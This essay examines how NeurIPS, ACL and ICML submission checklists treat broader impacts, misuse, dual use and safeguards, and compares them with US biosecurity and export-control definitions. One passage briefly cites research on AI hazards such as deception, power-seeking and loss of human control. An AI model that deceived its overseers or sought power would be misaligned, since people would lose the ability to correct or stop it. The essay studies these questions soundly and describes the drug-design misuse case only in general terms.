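# Conference submission checklists and responsible research release: how they define misuse, dual use and safeguards, and whether they work

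## What is a submission checklist, and how did questions about harm get onto it?

A submission checklist is a fixed set of questions that researchers answer about their paper when they submit it to a conference. Most of the questions concern ordinary scientific practice, such as whether the proofs are complete or whether other researchers could rerun the experiments. A smaller group concerns harm: whether the paper discusses bad effects on society, whether risky models or data come with safeguards, and whether the authors followed the licences on material they used.

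The best-known checklist is from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes it as yes/no questions that help authors check their work against the conference's standards for reproducibility, transparency and ethics. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, has a similar checklist. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks for a short written statement instead.

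### Conferences and the people who review for them

In AI research the conference paper is usually the main publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk only previews a journal article. Reviewers read the paper in full, the organisers publish it in the proceedings, and the authors cannot then publish the same work elsewhere. ICML's 2026 call for papers, for example, bars work already published or under review at another conference or a journal. NeurIPS received over 9,400 full papers in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, 2021).

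A submission requirement at one of these conferences therefore reaches thousands of research teams at once, which makes the submission form an attractive place to put rules. But the form gives organisers little control over release, because NeurIPS and ICML both let authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before anyone has reviewed the paper or read its checklist.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook divides the work of reviewing among several roles. Reviewers score the paper and comment on it without knowing who wrote it. An area chair finds the reviewers, leads their discussion and writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and explains the decision. Each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs and discusses their proposed decisions with the program chairs, who run the process. Authors can reply to their reviews. If a reviewer or area chair flags an ethical concern,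 ethics reviewers read the paper as well.

Most reviewers are also authors. ICML requires most submissions to supply one author who will review other papers, and the ACL adopted a similar rule in October 2026, after submissions had grown faster than the supply of reviewers. An answer about social harm is therefore likely to be read by another technical researcher who has many papers to review.

The ACL also separates reviewing from acceptance. Its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, collects submissions several times a year and produces reviews. Authors then take the reviews to a particular conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept the paper. The ACL's checklist belongs to the reviewing service, so the same form covers all the conferences that use the service.

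### The 2018 proposal

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) argued that peer review should consider the harms of computing research. It first appeared in 2018 as a post for the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. It criticized computing papers for promoting benefits and omitting harms, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects.

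Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers require every paper and grant proposal to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Papers already described plenty of positive impacts, so in practice this meant adding negative ones. Authors would have to support each impact they named with citations to research or reputable news coverage. As a rough first test of what counted as "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant media coverage. They also suggested that in many fields a reviewer could adopt the rule without a committee's approval, by applying it to the next paper they reviewed and citing the post as justification.

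They thought a paper should still be published even if its authors and reviewers agreed it would do more harm than good. They wanted harsher treatment for grant proposals, since taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them. For papers, the pressure would be reputational, with the community holding a pattern of harmful work against a researcher in hiring and promotion, much as it does with plagiarism. Hecht told Quartz that publications directly affect careers, and that having to present work with visible negative impacts "over and over again" would affect people's decisions.

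Two of the objections Hecht and colleagues anticipated have persisted. One is that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied, reasonably, that authors already predict uses whenever they claim benefits. The other is that authors would paste in boilerplate. They accepted that some would, but thought even boilerplate was better than silence. That reply is weaker, because readers learn nothing about a particular paper from a sentence that would fit any paper.

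### NeurIPS tries a statement, then a checklist

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea two years later. A discussion thread from the time, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes the 2020 rules. They required all authors to state the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The organisers also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

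The thread has only a handful of comments from self-selected readers, so it doesn't measure opinion in the field, but the worries they raised were sensible. One commenter pointed out that machine learning researchers have no training in analysing social consequences and would write about wildly different things without guidance. Another expected some authors to add fluff to look concerned, but still counted the policy as a small win. A third cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

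The statement lasted one year in that form. For 2021 the program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, made it part of a checklist. Since 2019 NeurIPS authors had filled in a reproducibility checklist, which was for checking experiments and did not cover social harm. The new checklist combined the reproducibility questions with questions about harm.

Beygelzimer and colleagues gave their reasons in a blog post. They had read authors' survey responses from 2020, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They also wanted authors to consider the questions while writing the paper, so they put the checklist in the LaTeX template, the file in which authors typeset their paper, where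 people would see it before the last day. They wanted authors to think about the negative impact of their work and hopefully address it, "but at least document" it.

Authors no longer wrote a separate section on broader impacts. They could discuss harm wherever it fitted in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which it had not in 2020. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritise societal impacts when using the extra space, but did not require it, so authors could use the page for another experiment instead.

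The task had also changed. Authors had to write a passage in 2020, but in 2021 they only had to say whether they had written one. NeurIPS's *Checklist*, in its original 2021 form, included "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" among four sub-questions for all authors. A "no" was acceptable in some cases and was not a ground for rejection. Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to insist on an argued and referenced account. The checklist only required authors to disclose whether an account existed, which is easier to comply with and much easier to administer across nine thousand papers.

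### The ACL copies the checklist and ICML revives the statement

Language researchers followed within months. Until late 2021, the ACL's reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, strongly encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility but did not collect them. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a single mandatory form, the Responsible NLP Research checklist (NLP stands for natural language processing). The program chairs of NAACL 2022, the ACL's North American conference, had developed it with the service's editors and others. They based it mostly on the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, with additions from two earlier checklists, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility.

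The chairs' motive differed somewhat from that at NeurIPS. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains that earlier organisers had found the flagging of papers for ethics review inconsistent, unclear and too late in the process. The chairs wanted the checklist to make flagging more uniform and to teach authors and reviewers what responsible practice looks like. At the same time, the service replaced one ethics question on the reviewers' form with three.

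ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* has five parts, A to E. All authors must answer part A, on limitations and potential risks. The others cover scientific artifacts (the ACL's term for data, code and models), computational experiments, human annotators or participants, and AI assistants. Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the data-use checklist that the original form drew on, updated the ARR checklist for the October 2024 reviewing cycle after discussions with the service's board. Authors submitted it as a separate PDF until February 2024, then as part of the main submission form. By late 2026 it had become a separate online form that lets authors skip parts that do not apply. Since the EMNLP conference of 2025, the completed checklist has been published with each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*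 (2025) gives transparency as the reason, along with the hope that authors will think harder about answers that everyone can see.

ICML adopted a free-text ethics statement three years after NeurIPS dropped its own as a separate section. ICML's 2024 program chairs made the statement compulsory and set up an ethics review committee, to bring the conference closer to NeurIPS and to ICLR, a third large machine learning conference (Kolter, Heller and colleagues, 2023, *ICML 2024*). The wording in the 2024 call is almost identical to the NeurIPS requirement of 2020. ICML also published a list of questions based on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist, but it offered these as guidelines for authors to check their papers against and did not require them to submit a form.

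The rule still stood in 2026. The impact statement goes in its own section at the end of the paper and does not count towards the page limit. If the work has only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning, authors may copy, word for word, ICML's statement that it has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more, and warns that the statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. Hecht and colleagues had discouraged boilerplate, but ICML's text spares authors with nothing to report from inventing something.

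### The NeurIPS form in 2026

The grouped questions of 2021 are now sixteen numbered items. The list below condenses NeurIPS's 2026 template, with an asterisk beside the four items most directly about harm and release. An "asset" is data, code or a model.

| Item | Subject | What authors say about their paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims | Whether the abstract and introduction match the contributions |
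| 2 | Limitations | Whether it discusses them |
| 3 | Theory | Whether it gives all assumptions and complete proofs |
| 4 | Reproducibility | Whether it discloses enough to reproduce the main results |
| 5 | Data and code | Whether it gives open access to them |
| 6 | Experimental setting | Whether it specifies training and test details |
| 7 | Statistical significance | Whether it reports error bars or similar information |
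| 8 | Computing resources | Whether it states what the experiments needed |
| 9 | Code of ethics | Whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS code |
| 10* | Broader impacts | Whether it discusses positive and negative effects on society |
| 11* | Safeguards | Whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse |
| 12* | Licences for existing assets | Whether it credits the owners, and states and respects the licence terms |
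| 13* | New assets | Whether documentation accompanies what the authors release |
| 14 | Crowdsourcing and human subjects | Whether it includes the instructions to participants and details of pay |
| 15 | Ethics board approval | Whether it describes risks to participants and the approval obtained |
| 16 | Use of language models | Whether it describes them where they are an important part of the method |

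Authors answer each item with yes, no or N/A. The general instructions give N/A two meanings, "not applicable" and "not available", and the notes under each item define it more specifically. On item 9, N/A means that the authors have not read the code of ethics. On item 10, it means that the work has no societal impact, and on item 11, that the paper poses none of the risks that item covers.

Authors may answer "no" if they justify it properly, and neither "no" nor N/A is generally a ground for rejection. NeurIPS does desk-reject papers that omit the checklist, meaning that it rejects them without judging their scientific merit. The template is firmest about the scientific items, warning that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on item 1 (claims) and, for papers with experiments, on item 4 (reproducibility). It gives no such warning for items 10 to 13.

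NeurIPS's own documents disagree about whether authors must justify their checklist answers. The template calls for one or two sentences of justification after every answer, "even for [N/A]". According to the official guidelines page, in a copy printed on 13 April 2026, authors can "optionally" write a justification, though NeurIPS also expects one for a "no". The page most likely preserves an older rule, since the 2021 chairs had made justifications optional. Following the template satisfies both versions, but an author who relies on the web page may answer the safeguards question with only "N/A" and believe the form is complete.

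### Authors as their own judges

All these forms rely on self-assessment. The people who answer did the work and want it accepted, and nobody else has checked their answers at that point. Item 15 differs because it concerns review by an institutional review board, a separate committee that vets research on human subjects and normally gives its approval before a study begins. Items 10 to 13 involve no such body, so the authors decide both whether their model carries a high risk of misuse and whether their safeguards deserve a "yes".

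The checklist's timing limits its effect. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, computer scientists usually think about undesirable outcomes in hindsight, for instance once a venue has required an ethics statement, when it is too late to change course. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs hoped that putting a checklist in the template would prompt earlier reflection, but authors typically open the template when they have results to write up. At that stage they can still add a paragraph, choose a licence or hold back a model, but they cannot easily pick a different project.

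At the ACL, authors may complete the form even later, up to 48 hours after the submission deadline. The paper is final by then, so someone who discovers that it lacks a risk discussion can only report that it is missing. ACL Rolling Review recommends reading the questions as early as possible because some concern steps to plan before the research starts, such as ethics board approval. It also suggests uploading an unfinished draft before the deadline, which opens the checklist while there is still time to fix the paper.

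## Which harms do the forms name, and which papers must discuss them?

Authors judge their own papers, so the examples printed beside a question matter a good deal. Someone with no training in social consequences will probably look first for the harms those examples name.

Item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist, on broader impacts, gives four kinds of negative impact as examples: malicious or unintended uses, fairness, privacy and security. It illustrates the first with disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, and the second with technology that could make decisions with unfair effects on specific groups. It gives no illustration for privacy or security.

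ACL Rolling Review has the same four categories in its item A2, on potential risks, but gives examples of all of them. Its privacy example is a paper on stealing models or data, and its security example is adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A2 also includes environmental impact, such as from training huge models, and the exclusion of historically disadvantaged groups. Under A2, authors should also consider whether their work draws attention to some languages or topics at the expense of others.

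ICML has no checklist. Its categories are the flags that reviewers use to send a paper to ethics review, and ICML's *Research Ethics* lists six. Several concern how the authors did the research rather than how others might use it. Papers flagged for plagiarism, fraud and similar matters skip ethics review and go straight to the program chairs.

| Harm or concern | NeurIPS item 10 | ACL item A2 | ICML 2026 flags |
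|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or unintended use | Disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance | The same three examples | "Inappropriate potential applications" |
| Fairness | Decisions that unfairly affect specific groups | Disadvantage to or exclusion of groups; neglect of some languages | Bias in applications such as hiring |
| Privacy | Named, no example | Stealing models or data | Identifiable people in research outputs |
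| Security | Named, no example | Adversarial attacks | Named with privacy, no separate example |
| Environment | Not named | Training huge models | Not named |
| Human rights | Not named | Not named | Named, with weapons as the example |
| Legal compliance | Not named | Not named | EU AI Act, data protection, copyright, terms of use |
| Research practice and integrity | Left to other items | Left to other items | Ethics board approval, consent, plagiarism, fraud |
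| Biological or chemical weapons | Not named | Not named | Only weapons in general |
| Offensive cyber capability | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Not named | Not named | Not named |

### ICML's list of banned practices

The flag for legal compliance contains the most specific list in any of these documents. In 2024 ICML mentioned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but not the EU AI Act. The ICML page now lists eight kinds of AI system that the Act bans:

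- systems that manipulate people subliminally or deceptively and so cause significant harm
- systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty
- systems that rate people on their social behaviour or personality, to their detriment
- systems that predict from personality whether someone will commit a crime
- systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
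- systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- systems that use biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits
- systems that collect biometric data in public in real time for law enforcement, with very limited exceptions

*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban covers placing such systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. The EU AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it doesn't cover product research until the product reaches the market or enters service. A laboratory can therefore usually publish a method for inferring employees' emotions, while an employer who installs it may break the law. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the Act "where applicable", but it will seldom apply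 to a typical paper. The list is more useful for deciding what to include in an impact statement. A statement for an emotion recogniser, for example, ought to mention that one obvious use of the work is illegal in the EU.

The list is also out of date. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports that a further ban took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban came after ICML 2026, which met in July, but anyone who consults the same page for a later paper on image generation will miss the ban most relevant to it.

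### Two prohibitions and many requests

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, the subject of item 9, is more detailed. Its section on social consequences covers eight areas: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. It sets a flat prohibition in only two of them.

On safety, NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. Because the rule depends on the goal of the work, it would not cover a method for tracking small objects from the air that was built for search and rescue, even if the method could make an armed drone deadlier. The 2026 handbook gives a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons as an example of a clear breach. Few authors would describe their work that way, so the rule probably stops very little research.

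Under human rights, NeurIPS prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". NeurIPS does not seem to read this literally, which would rule out a paper on a new way to attack software or on a text generator that fraudsters could use. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) describes defences and other mitigations as the expected response to a new adversarial attack, as in computer security. The Code also does not specify which country's law applies, and the 2023 guidelines acknowledge that conduct illegal in one country may be legal in another.

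The Code's provisions on other harms are requests of varying strength. Authors should consider whether their technology could foreseeably injure or kill people, whether it could shut people out of healthcare, education or credit, and whether it will damage the environment, for instance by promoting fossil fuel extraction. They should inspect their models and data for bias. If an application could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents, they should take concrete steps to prevent this. On deception and harassment, they should "communicate" whether people could use their approach for fraud, hate speech or the impersonation of public figures. The provision on surveillance comes closest to a third prohibition, since it says that surveillance "should not" be used to predict protected characteristics or endanger anyone. NeurIPS also "strongly" discourages work that could deny people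 rights such as privacy, speech or liberty, but does not refuse it.

The Code is firmer about the treatment of participants and data than about harmful uses. Authors "must" pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum rate and "must" respect dataset licences, but they only "should consider" whether their technology could kill someone. A practical reason for the difference is that a conference can ask what authors paid, but nobody can check a use that has not happened yet.

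### The direct-path rule

Item 10 does not require every paper to discuss harm. Most machine learning papers present general methods. According to the 2023 NeurIPS guidelines, these are hard to assess because ethical problems are easier to see in a deployed application than in an optimisation algorithm, and because real-world effects often come from many papers together. The 2026 form therefore exempts foundational research that is not tied to a particular application, but authors should still say so "if there is a direct path to any negative applications".

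NeurIPS does not define a direct path, but it gives two examples. Authors who improve the quality of generative models, which produce images, text or sound, can legitimately point out that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes (realistic fabricated footage) for disinformation. Authors who present a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks (adjusting their parameters during training) need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

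Both examples end in the same harm, so the distinction seems to depend on how much work remains before anyone gets hurt and whether the contribution helps the harmful use in particular. A propagandist could use the better generator more or less as published, and its more convincing output directly improves deepfakes. With the optimiser, the propagandist still has to choose a model, collect data and train it, and the optimiser helps a cancer researcher just as much.

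NeurIPS tells authors that they "should" point out a direct path to negative applications, but it describes mentioning deepfakes only as "legitimate". It therefore gives a clear example of a paper that need not discuss harms, but no equally clear example of one that must.

The rule also ignores the size of a paper's contribution to harm. An optimiser that halved the cost of training might do more for deepfake production than a slight gain in image quality. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to demands for a direct link between research and a failure, because they exclude remote and indirect causes. They were defending safety research with diffuse benefits, but the point applies equally to diffuse harms. It is harder to apply to a checklist, because if every indirect contribution counted, every optimiser paper would need the same paragraph on deepfakes.

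Drug design falls between the two examples. A paper that introduces a model for proposing new molecules and scoring their therapeutic promise is not foundational, because it has a definite application. That application is medicine, but the route to harm is already known. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers inverted a model optimised for therapeutics and it generated lethal compounds. Somebody would still have to make the molecules, and the same paper describes hands-on laboratory skill as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The drug model therefore resembles the optimiser in how much work remains before it could cause harm, but it resembles the generator in how specifically it helps the harmful use.

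The authors should report the path because other researchers have demonstrated it, it depends on the paper's own contribution, and mentioning it takes two sentences. A NeurIPS reviewer might also insist on it, since the NeurIPS handbook lists failure to discuss dual-use implications (roughly, that a method can serve harmful as well as legitimate ends) as an example of a clear ethics concern.

The 2023 guidelines distinguished between incidental and inseparable applications. If a harmful application was incidental, authors were expected to swap it for another; the extreme example was replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification. If it was inseparable from the contribution, as in reconstructing a face from speech, reviewers were expected to ask whether the scientific merit outweighed the potential harm. If a paper presents a general network for graph-shaped data and tests it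 on molecules only because a standard benchmark existed, the molecules are incidental, and under the direct-path rule the authors could probably say nothing about harms. The 2023 guidelines were stricter on one point, because authors were expected to note potential misuses even if they had swapped the application.

### Softer rules at the ACL and ICML

ACL Rolling Review also expects many papers to be foundational, but it encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path" to an application, good or bad. The path need not be direct, so this covers more papers than the NeurIPS rule. It also asks less of authors, because NeurIPS says they "should" point out a direct path, while ACL only encourages discussion. An author with a generic optimiser could easily see a path to deepfakes and would then have to decide whether to discuss the risks.

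ICML says authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data, and strongly encourages them to propose mitigations where feasible. Some risks, particularly those from general-purpose methods that people apply "in unforeseeable or speculative ways", may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research. Authors need not address these "comprehensively", so ICML could still expect a brief mention.

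"Unforeseeable" and "speculative" are different excuses for not discussing a harmful use. Authors cannot write about a use they could not foresee, but they can foresee a speculative use that nobody has yet shown to work. Neither excuse holds once a demonstration is published, so the drug-design authors could not have relied on either after 2022. The exception therefore covers fewer uses as evidence accumulates, at least for authors who follow the literature on misuse.

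ICML's standard sentence, for papers with nothing to highlight, covers consequences that are "well established" in the field, so the test is how familiar a harm is rather than how direct. Deepfakes are a direct result of better image generators and are now very familiar. Researchers who build such a generator could therefore argue that the standard sentence is enough, although the ethics guidelines would have them identify the risk. The safer reading is that the sentence suits the optimiser but not the generator. ICML excuses position papers, which argue for a view about the field, from the statement altogether, because the paper itself should explain its impact.

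The standard sentence does have one advantage over the NeurIPS form, because authors who use it concede that their work has consequences. Authors who answer N/A to item 10 of the form claim that their work has no societal impact, which is hardly credible for an optimiser that makes all training cheaper. Those who choose N/A because they think the question doesn't apply to papers like theirs make a much stronger claim than they intend. For the optimiser, the authors should answer "no" and explain that the paper has no direct path to a harmful application.

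### Severe hazards missing from the lists

None of the three lists names biological or chemical weapons. ICML's comes nearest, giving weapons in general as an example of a human rights concern. NeurIPS has addressed the problem elsewhere. In its 2023 guidelines it told reviewers that drug-discovery methods could also help design biochemical weapons, and the Code's reading list includes an article on the subject. The conference also hosted a workshop on biosecurity safeguards for generative AI, whose organisers called AI biosecurity "dangerously underexplored" on the NeurIPS (2025) workshop page. But an author who reads only item 10 will see disinformation and fake profiles mentioned, and not these weapons. The omission matters more than it did in 2021. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that general-purpose AI can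 supply detailed information relevant to developing such weapons, including laboratory instructions and troubleshooting.

Offensive cyber capability, meaning AI that can break into other people's computers, is also missing, though this is harder to notice because all three venues use the word "security". The ACL's security examples are attacks on models, and ICML illustrates its joint privacy and security flag with personal data. The NeurIPS Code covers applications that open security vulnerabilities and asks for responsible disclosure when a paper exposes one. None of these provisions quite describes a model that finds and exploits weaknesses by itself.

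*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on autonomous agents for cyberattacks, found that 57% recognised that their work was dual-use and 15% reported countermeasures. Naming this type of research as a category on the form might prompt discussion of dual use in the other 43%. Those papers would not necessarily report countermeasures, since 77% of the papers that recognised dual use reported no concrete ones.

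Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, appears on none of the lists either. The 2023 guidelines for reviewers again come closest, as they include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe several such hazards, including deception, power-seeking and goals that emerge unexpectedly during training. They call these hazards speculative, and ICML's exception covers speculative applications of general-purpose methods, so an ICML author could probably leave them out.

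### A short list or a longer one?

There are decent reasons to keep the lists short and general. Naming a topic invites people to react to the topic itself. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, warn reviewers against assuming that every dataset on a sensitive subject, or every paper in a high-stakes field such as medicine, needs an ethics review. Too many flags burden the process and may hold back valuable research. If item 10 named "chemical weapons", some reviewers would presumably start flagging chemistry. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly argues that governance should depend on risk rather than scientific field or terminology, since a system that improves chemical synthesis may support both medicines and poisons. Specific lists also need updating, as ICML's has shown.

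The argument for naming severe hazards starts from what is at stake. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a notional formula, in which the multiplication signs stand only for interaction:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

Fake profiles do damage, but societies can detect and remove them. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. Because the formula divides by that ability, the risk would then grow without limit. On this view, a low probability is no reason to leave the hazard off a list. But the formula is too sweeping to guide a single paper. It ranks any hazard that people have no ability to cope with above all others, however unlikely, and it doesn't help authors tell whether their own work contributes to that hazard.

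A more modest argument seems stronger. The lists already name specific harms, such as fake profiles (NeurIPS) and the training of huge models (ACL), and these examples direct authors towards some harms and away from others. Adding a severe hazard would make the lists no less general than they are now. Careful wording is a better answer to Alikhani and Prabhakaran's worry about false flags. For instance, an item could describe what a method enables ("could help someone design a toxic compound") instead of the field it belongs to.

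*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further and proposes a separate disclosure field, where authors would state foreseeable military applications, the circumstances in which they object to deployment, and recommended conditions of use. This would make military uses much harder to overlook, but it would do little about non-military risks from biology or cyberattacks. It would also give researchers who work on optimisers another field to fill in with "none". NeurIPS could make a smaller change now by copying the drug-discovery example from its 2023 reviewer guidelines into item 10, where authors would see it.

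## What do "misuse" and "dual use" mean on these forms?

Item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist gives examples of harm and also a way for authors to look for unlisted harms. It asks them to consider harms that could arise when people use the technology as intended and it works correctly, when people use it as intended but it gives incorrect results, and when people misuse it, whether the misuse is "intentional or unintentional".

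### Working, failing and misused

A face-recognition model built to help police find suspects could harm people in three ways. If it works as intended, police could also use it to identify everyone at a lawful demonstration. A more accurate model would make this harm worse, and authors probably overlook it most easily because they report accuracy as success. If the model makes a mistake, police may arrest a stranger who resembles the suspect, and better accuracy would reduce that risk. Deliberate misuse would be a stalker running the model on a photograph of someone he saw on a train.

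Unintentional misuse is harder to classify. Suppose the authors trained the model on adults, and a charity tries it on photographs of missing children without knowing that it performs badly on them. The charity has used the model outside its purpose, which is misuse, but the harm comes from a wrong answer, as in the second situation. Which situation applies depends on whether the authors said the model was only for adults, because the charity cannot have departed from an intended use that they never described.

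The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A sentence about age in the documentation would have helped the charity but would not have stopped the stalker. Other taxonomies also separate the two. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which sorts published accounts of AI risk into seven domains, has one domain for malicious actors and misuse and another for failures and limitations of AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability", and a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail. By those definitions, the stalker is a threat and the child's mismatch is a failure mode.

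This ambiguity matters little for item 10, because an author who describes the harm has answered the question whichever situation the harm belongs to. It matters more for item 11, where a high risk of misuse makes safeguards necessary. If accidental misuse counts there too, a diagnostic model that hospitals are likely to try on the wrong patients would need a controlled release. NeurIPS probably means deliberate abuse, but the wording of item 11 isn't limited to it.

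### A label that covers everything

Item A2 of ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, on potential risks, has nearly the same three situations, but it presents them as the meaning of "dual use" and counts "benefits or harms" in each. This definition seems to cover almost any technology. It includes a translation system that gets a medicine dose wrong, even though nobody has misused it, and one that correctly translates a menu for a tourist.

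The ACL based most of its form on the NeurIPS checklist, and probably took the situations from there and added the label. But language researchers had already used the term loosely. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny Roses* that a well-known 2016 paper by Hovy and Spruit described dual use as "unintended consequences of research", which leaves out malicious reuse. Kaffee and colleagues use the term only for malicious reuse. Authors filling in the ACL form could therefore interpret "dual use" in incompatible ways.

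The situations themselves are still useful, because an author who works through them will consider malfunction, the most likely harm from most language systems. But someone who knows "dual use" from biology or export law may see the label, think of weapons and skip the rest.

The question in item 11 of the NeurIPS checklist mentions only misuse, but the guidance beneath it says that models with a high risk for "misuse or dual-use" need safeguards. NeurIPS uses the same phrase in its Code of Ethics and defines neither term in either place. A high risk of dual use is an odd idea, because misuse is an event that can be more or less likely, while dual use normally means a capacity to serve both legitimate and harmful ends, which a model either has or lacks. Any general language model has this capacity, so if the capacity alone were enough, nearly every language model that researchers release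 would need safeguards. If NeurIPS means only a high risk that someone will exploit the capacity, "misuse" already covers it.

### Dual use in the life sciences

Biologists faced this problem earlier and addressed it with two terms. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, traces the broader term, "dual-use research", to a 2004 National Research Council report, which defined it as research that others could misapply to cause substantial damage to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. The narrower term, "dual use research of concern", referred to the especially harmful subset. US policy then applied oversight only to that subset.

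The most developed version is in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). Dual use research, in that policy, is legitimate research whose results people can use for "benevolent or harmful purposes". To be "of concern", life-science research had to meet further conditions:

- **Likelihood:** Relevant experts would expect it to yield something harmful with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.
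- **Modification:** Someone could misapply the results with "no, or only minor, modification". The 2012 wording, which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* quotes, had been "directly misapplied". (ASPR is the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.)
- **Severity:** The misapplication would pose a significant threat, with potential consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment, national security or similar interests.

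Oversight was mandatory only for research in this category that involved a listed pathogen or toxin and that researchers expected to produce one of nine results, such as making the pathogen spread more easily.

This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. An executive order of 5 May directed agencies to revise or replace it, and on 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy does not define dual use. Its central term is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work on a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims to produce, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund such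 research, and projects that might fall under the definition need independent review first.

The old definition depended on what somebody might do with the results, while the new one does not require a misuser, because a more dangerous pathogen can cause the same consequences by escaping from a laboratory. The new definition therefore has no test of how much modification a misuser would need. It also drops the list of agents, which the government calls a shift to a "risk-based approach".

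Neither policy covers much computational research. In 2024 the government issued voluntary guidance encouraging institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent designed by computer. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov noted in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

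### Dual use in export control

Export control uses a much simpler test. The European Union's definition of dual use, as Kaffee and colleagues quote it, covers "goods, software and technology that can be used for both civilian and military applications". It has no threshold for directness, severity or modification, and on its own it would include a laptop. Authorities make it workable by listing the specific items that need a licence.

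The export-control sense of "dual use" is separate from the biological one. In its 2024 policy, the U.S. Government warned that its use of the term there should not be taken to indicate which export rules apply. The export definition also fits machine learning badly. It includes harmless software that an army finds useful, but omits fraud, harassment and the oppression of minorities, which can happen without military involvement.

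Kaffee and colleagues wrote their own definition for this reason. They define dual use as the "malicious reuse" of research or technical products whose makers meant no harm. This excludes unintended harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tasks whose primary use is harmful. Their example of such a task is predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. Both exclusions make sense for a definition of dual use, but a form that covered only dual use in this sense would miss both kinds of harm.

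The definition also exempts governments too broadly. Kaffee and colleagues include "violence" but not "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power perceive as justified. Read literally, this would exclude surveillance that a government has authorised for itself, yet their checklist includes a question about surveillance by governments.

### The drug-design model

The definitions lead to different answers about a drug-design model that researchers used to propose lethal compounds. NeurIPS lists the case as further reading under "Dual use problem". Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the case in 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which had built the model to propose new drug molecules. The model rewarded molecules that it predicted would act on a disease target and penalised those it predicted would be toxic.

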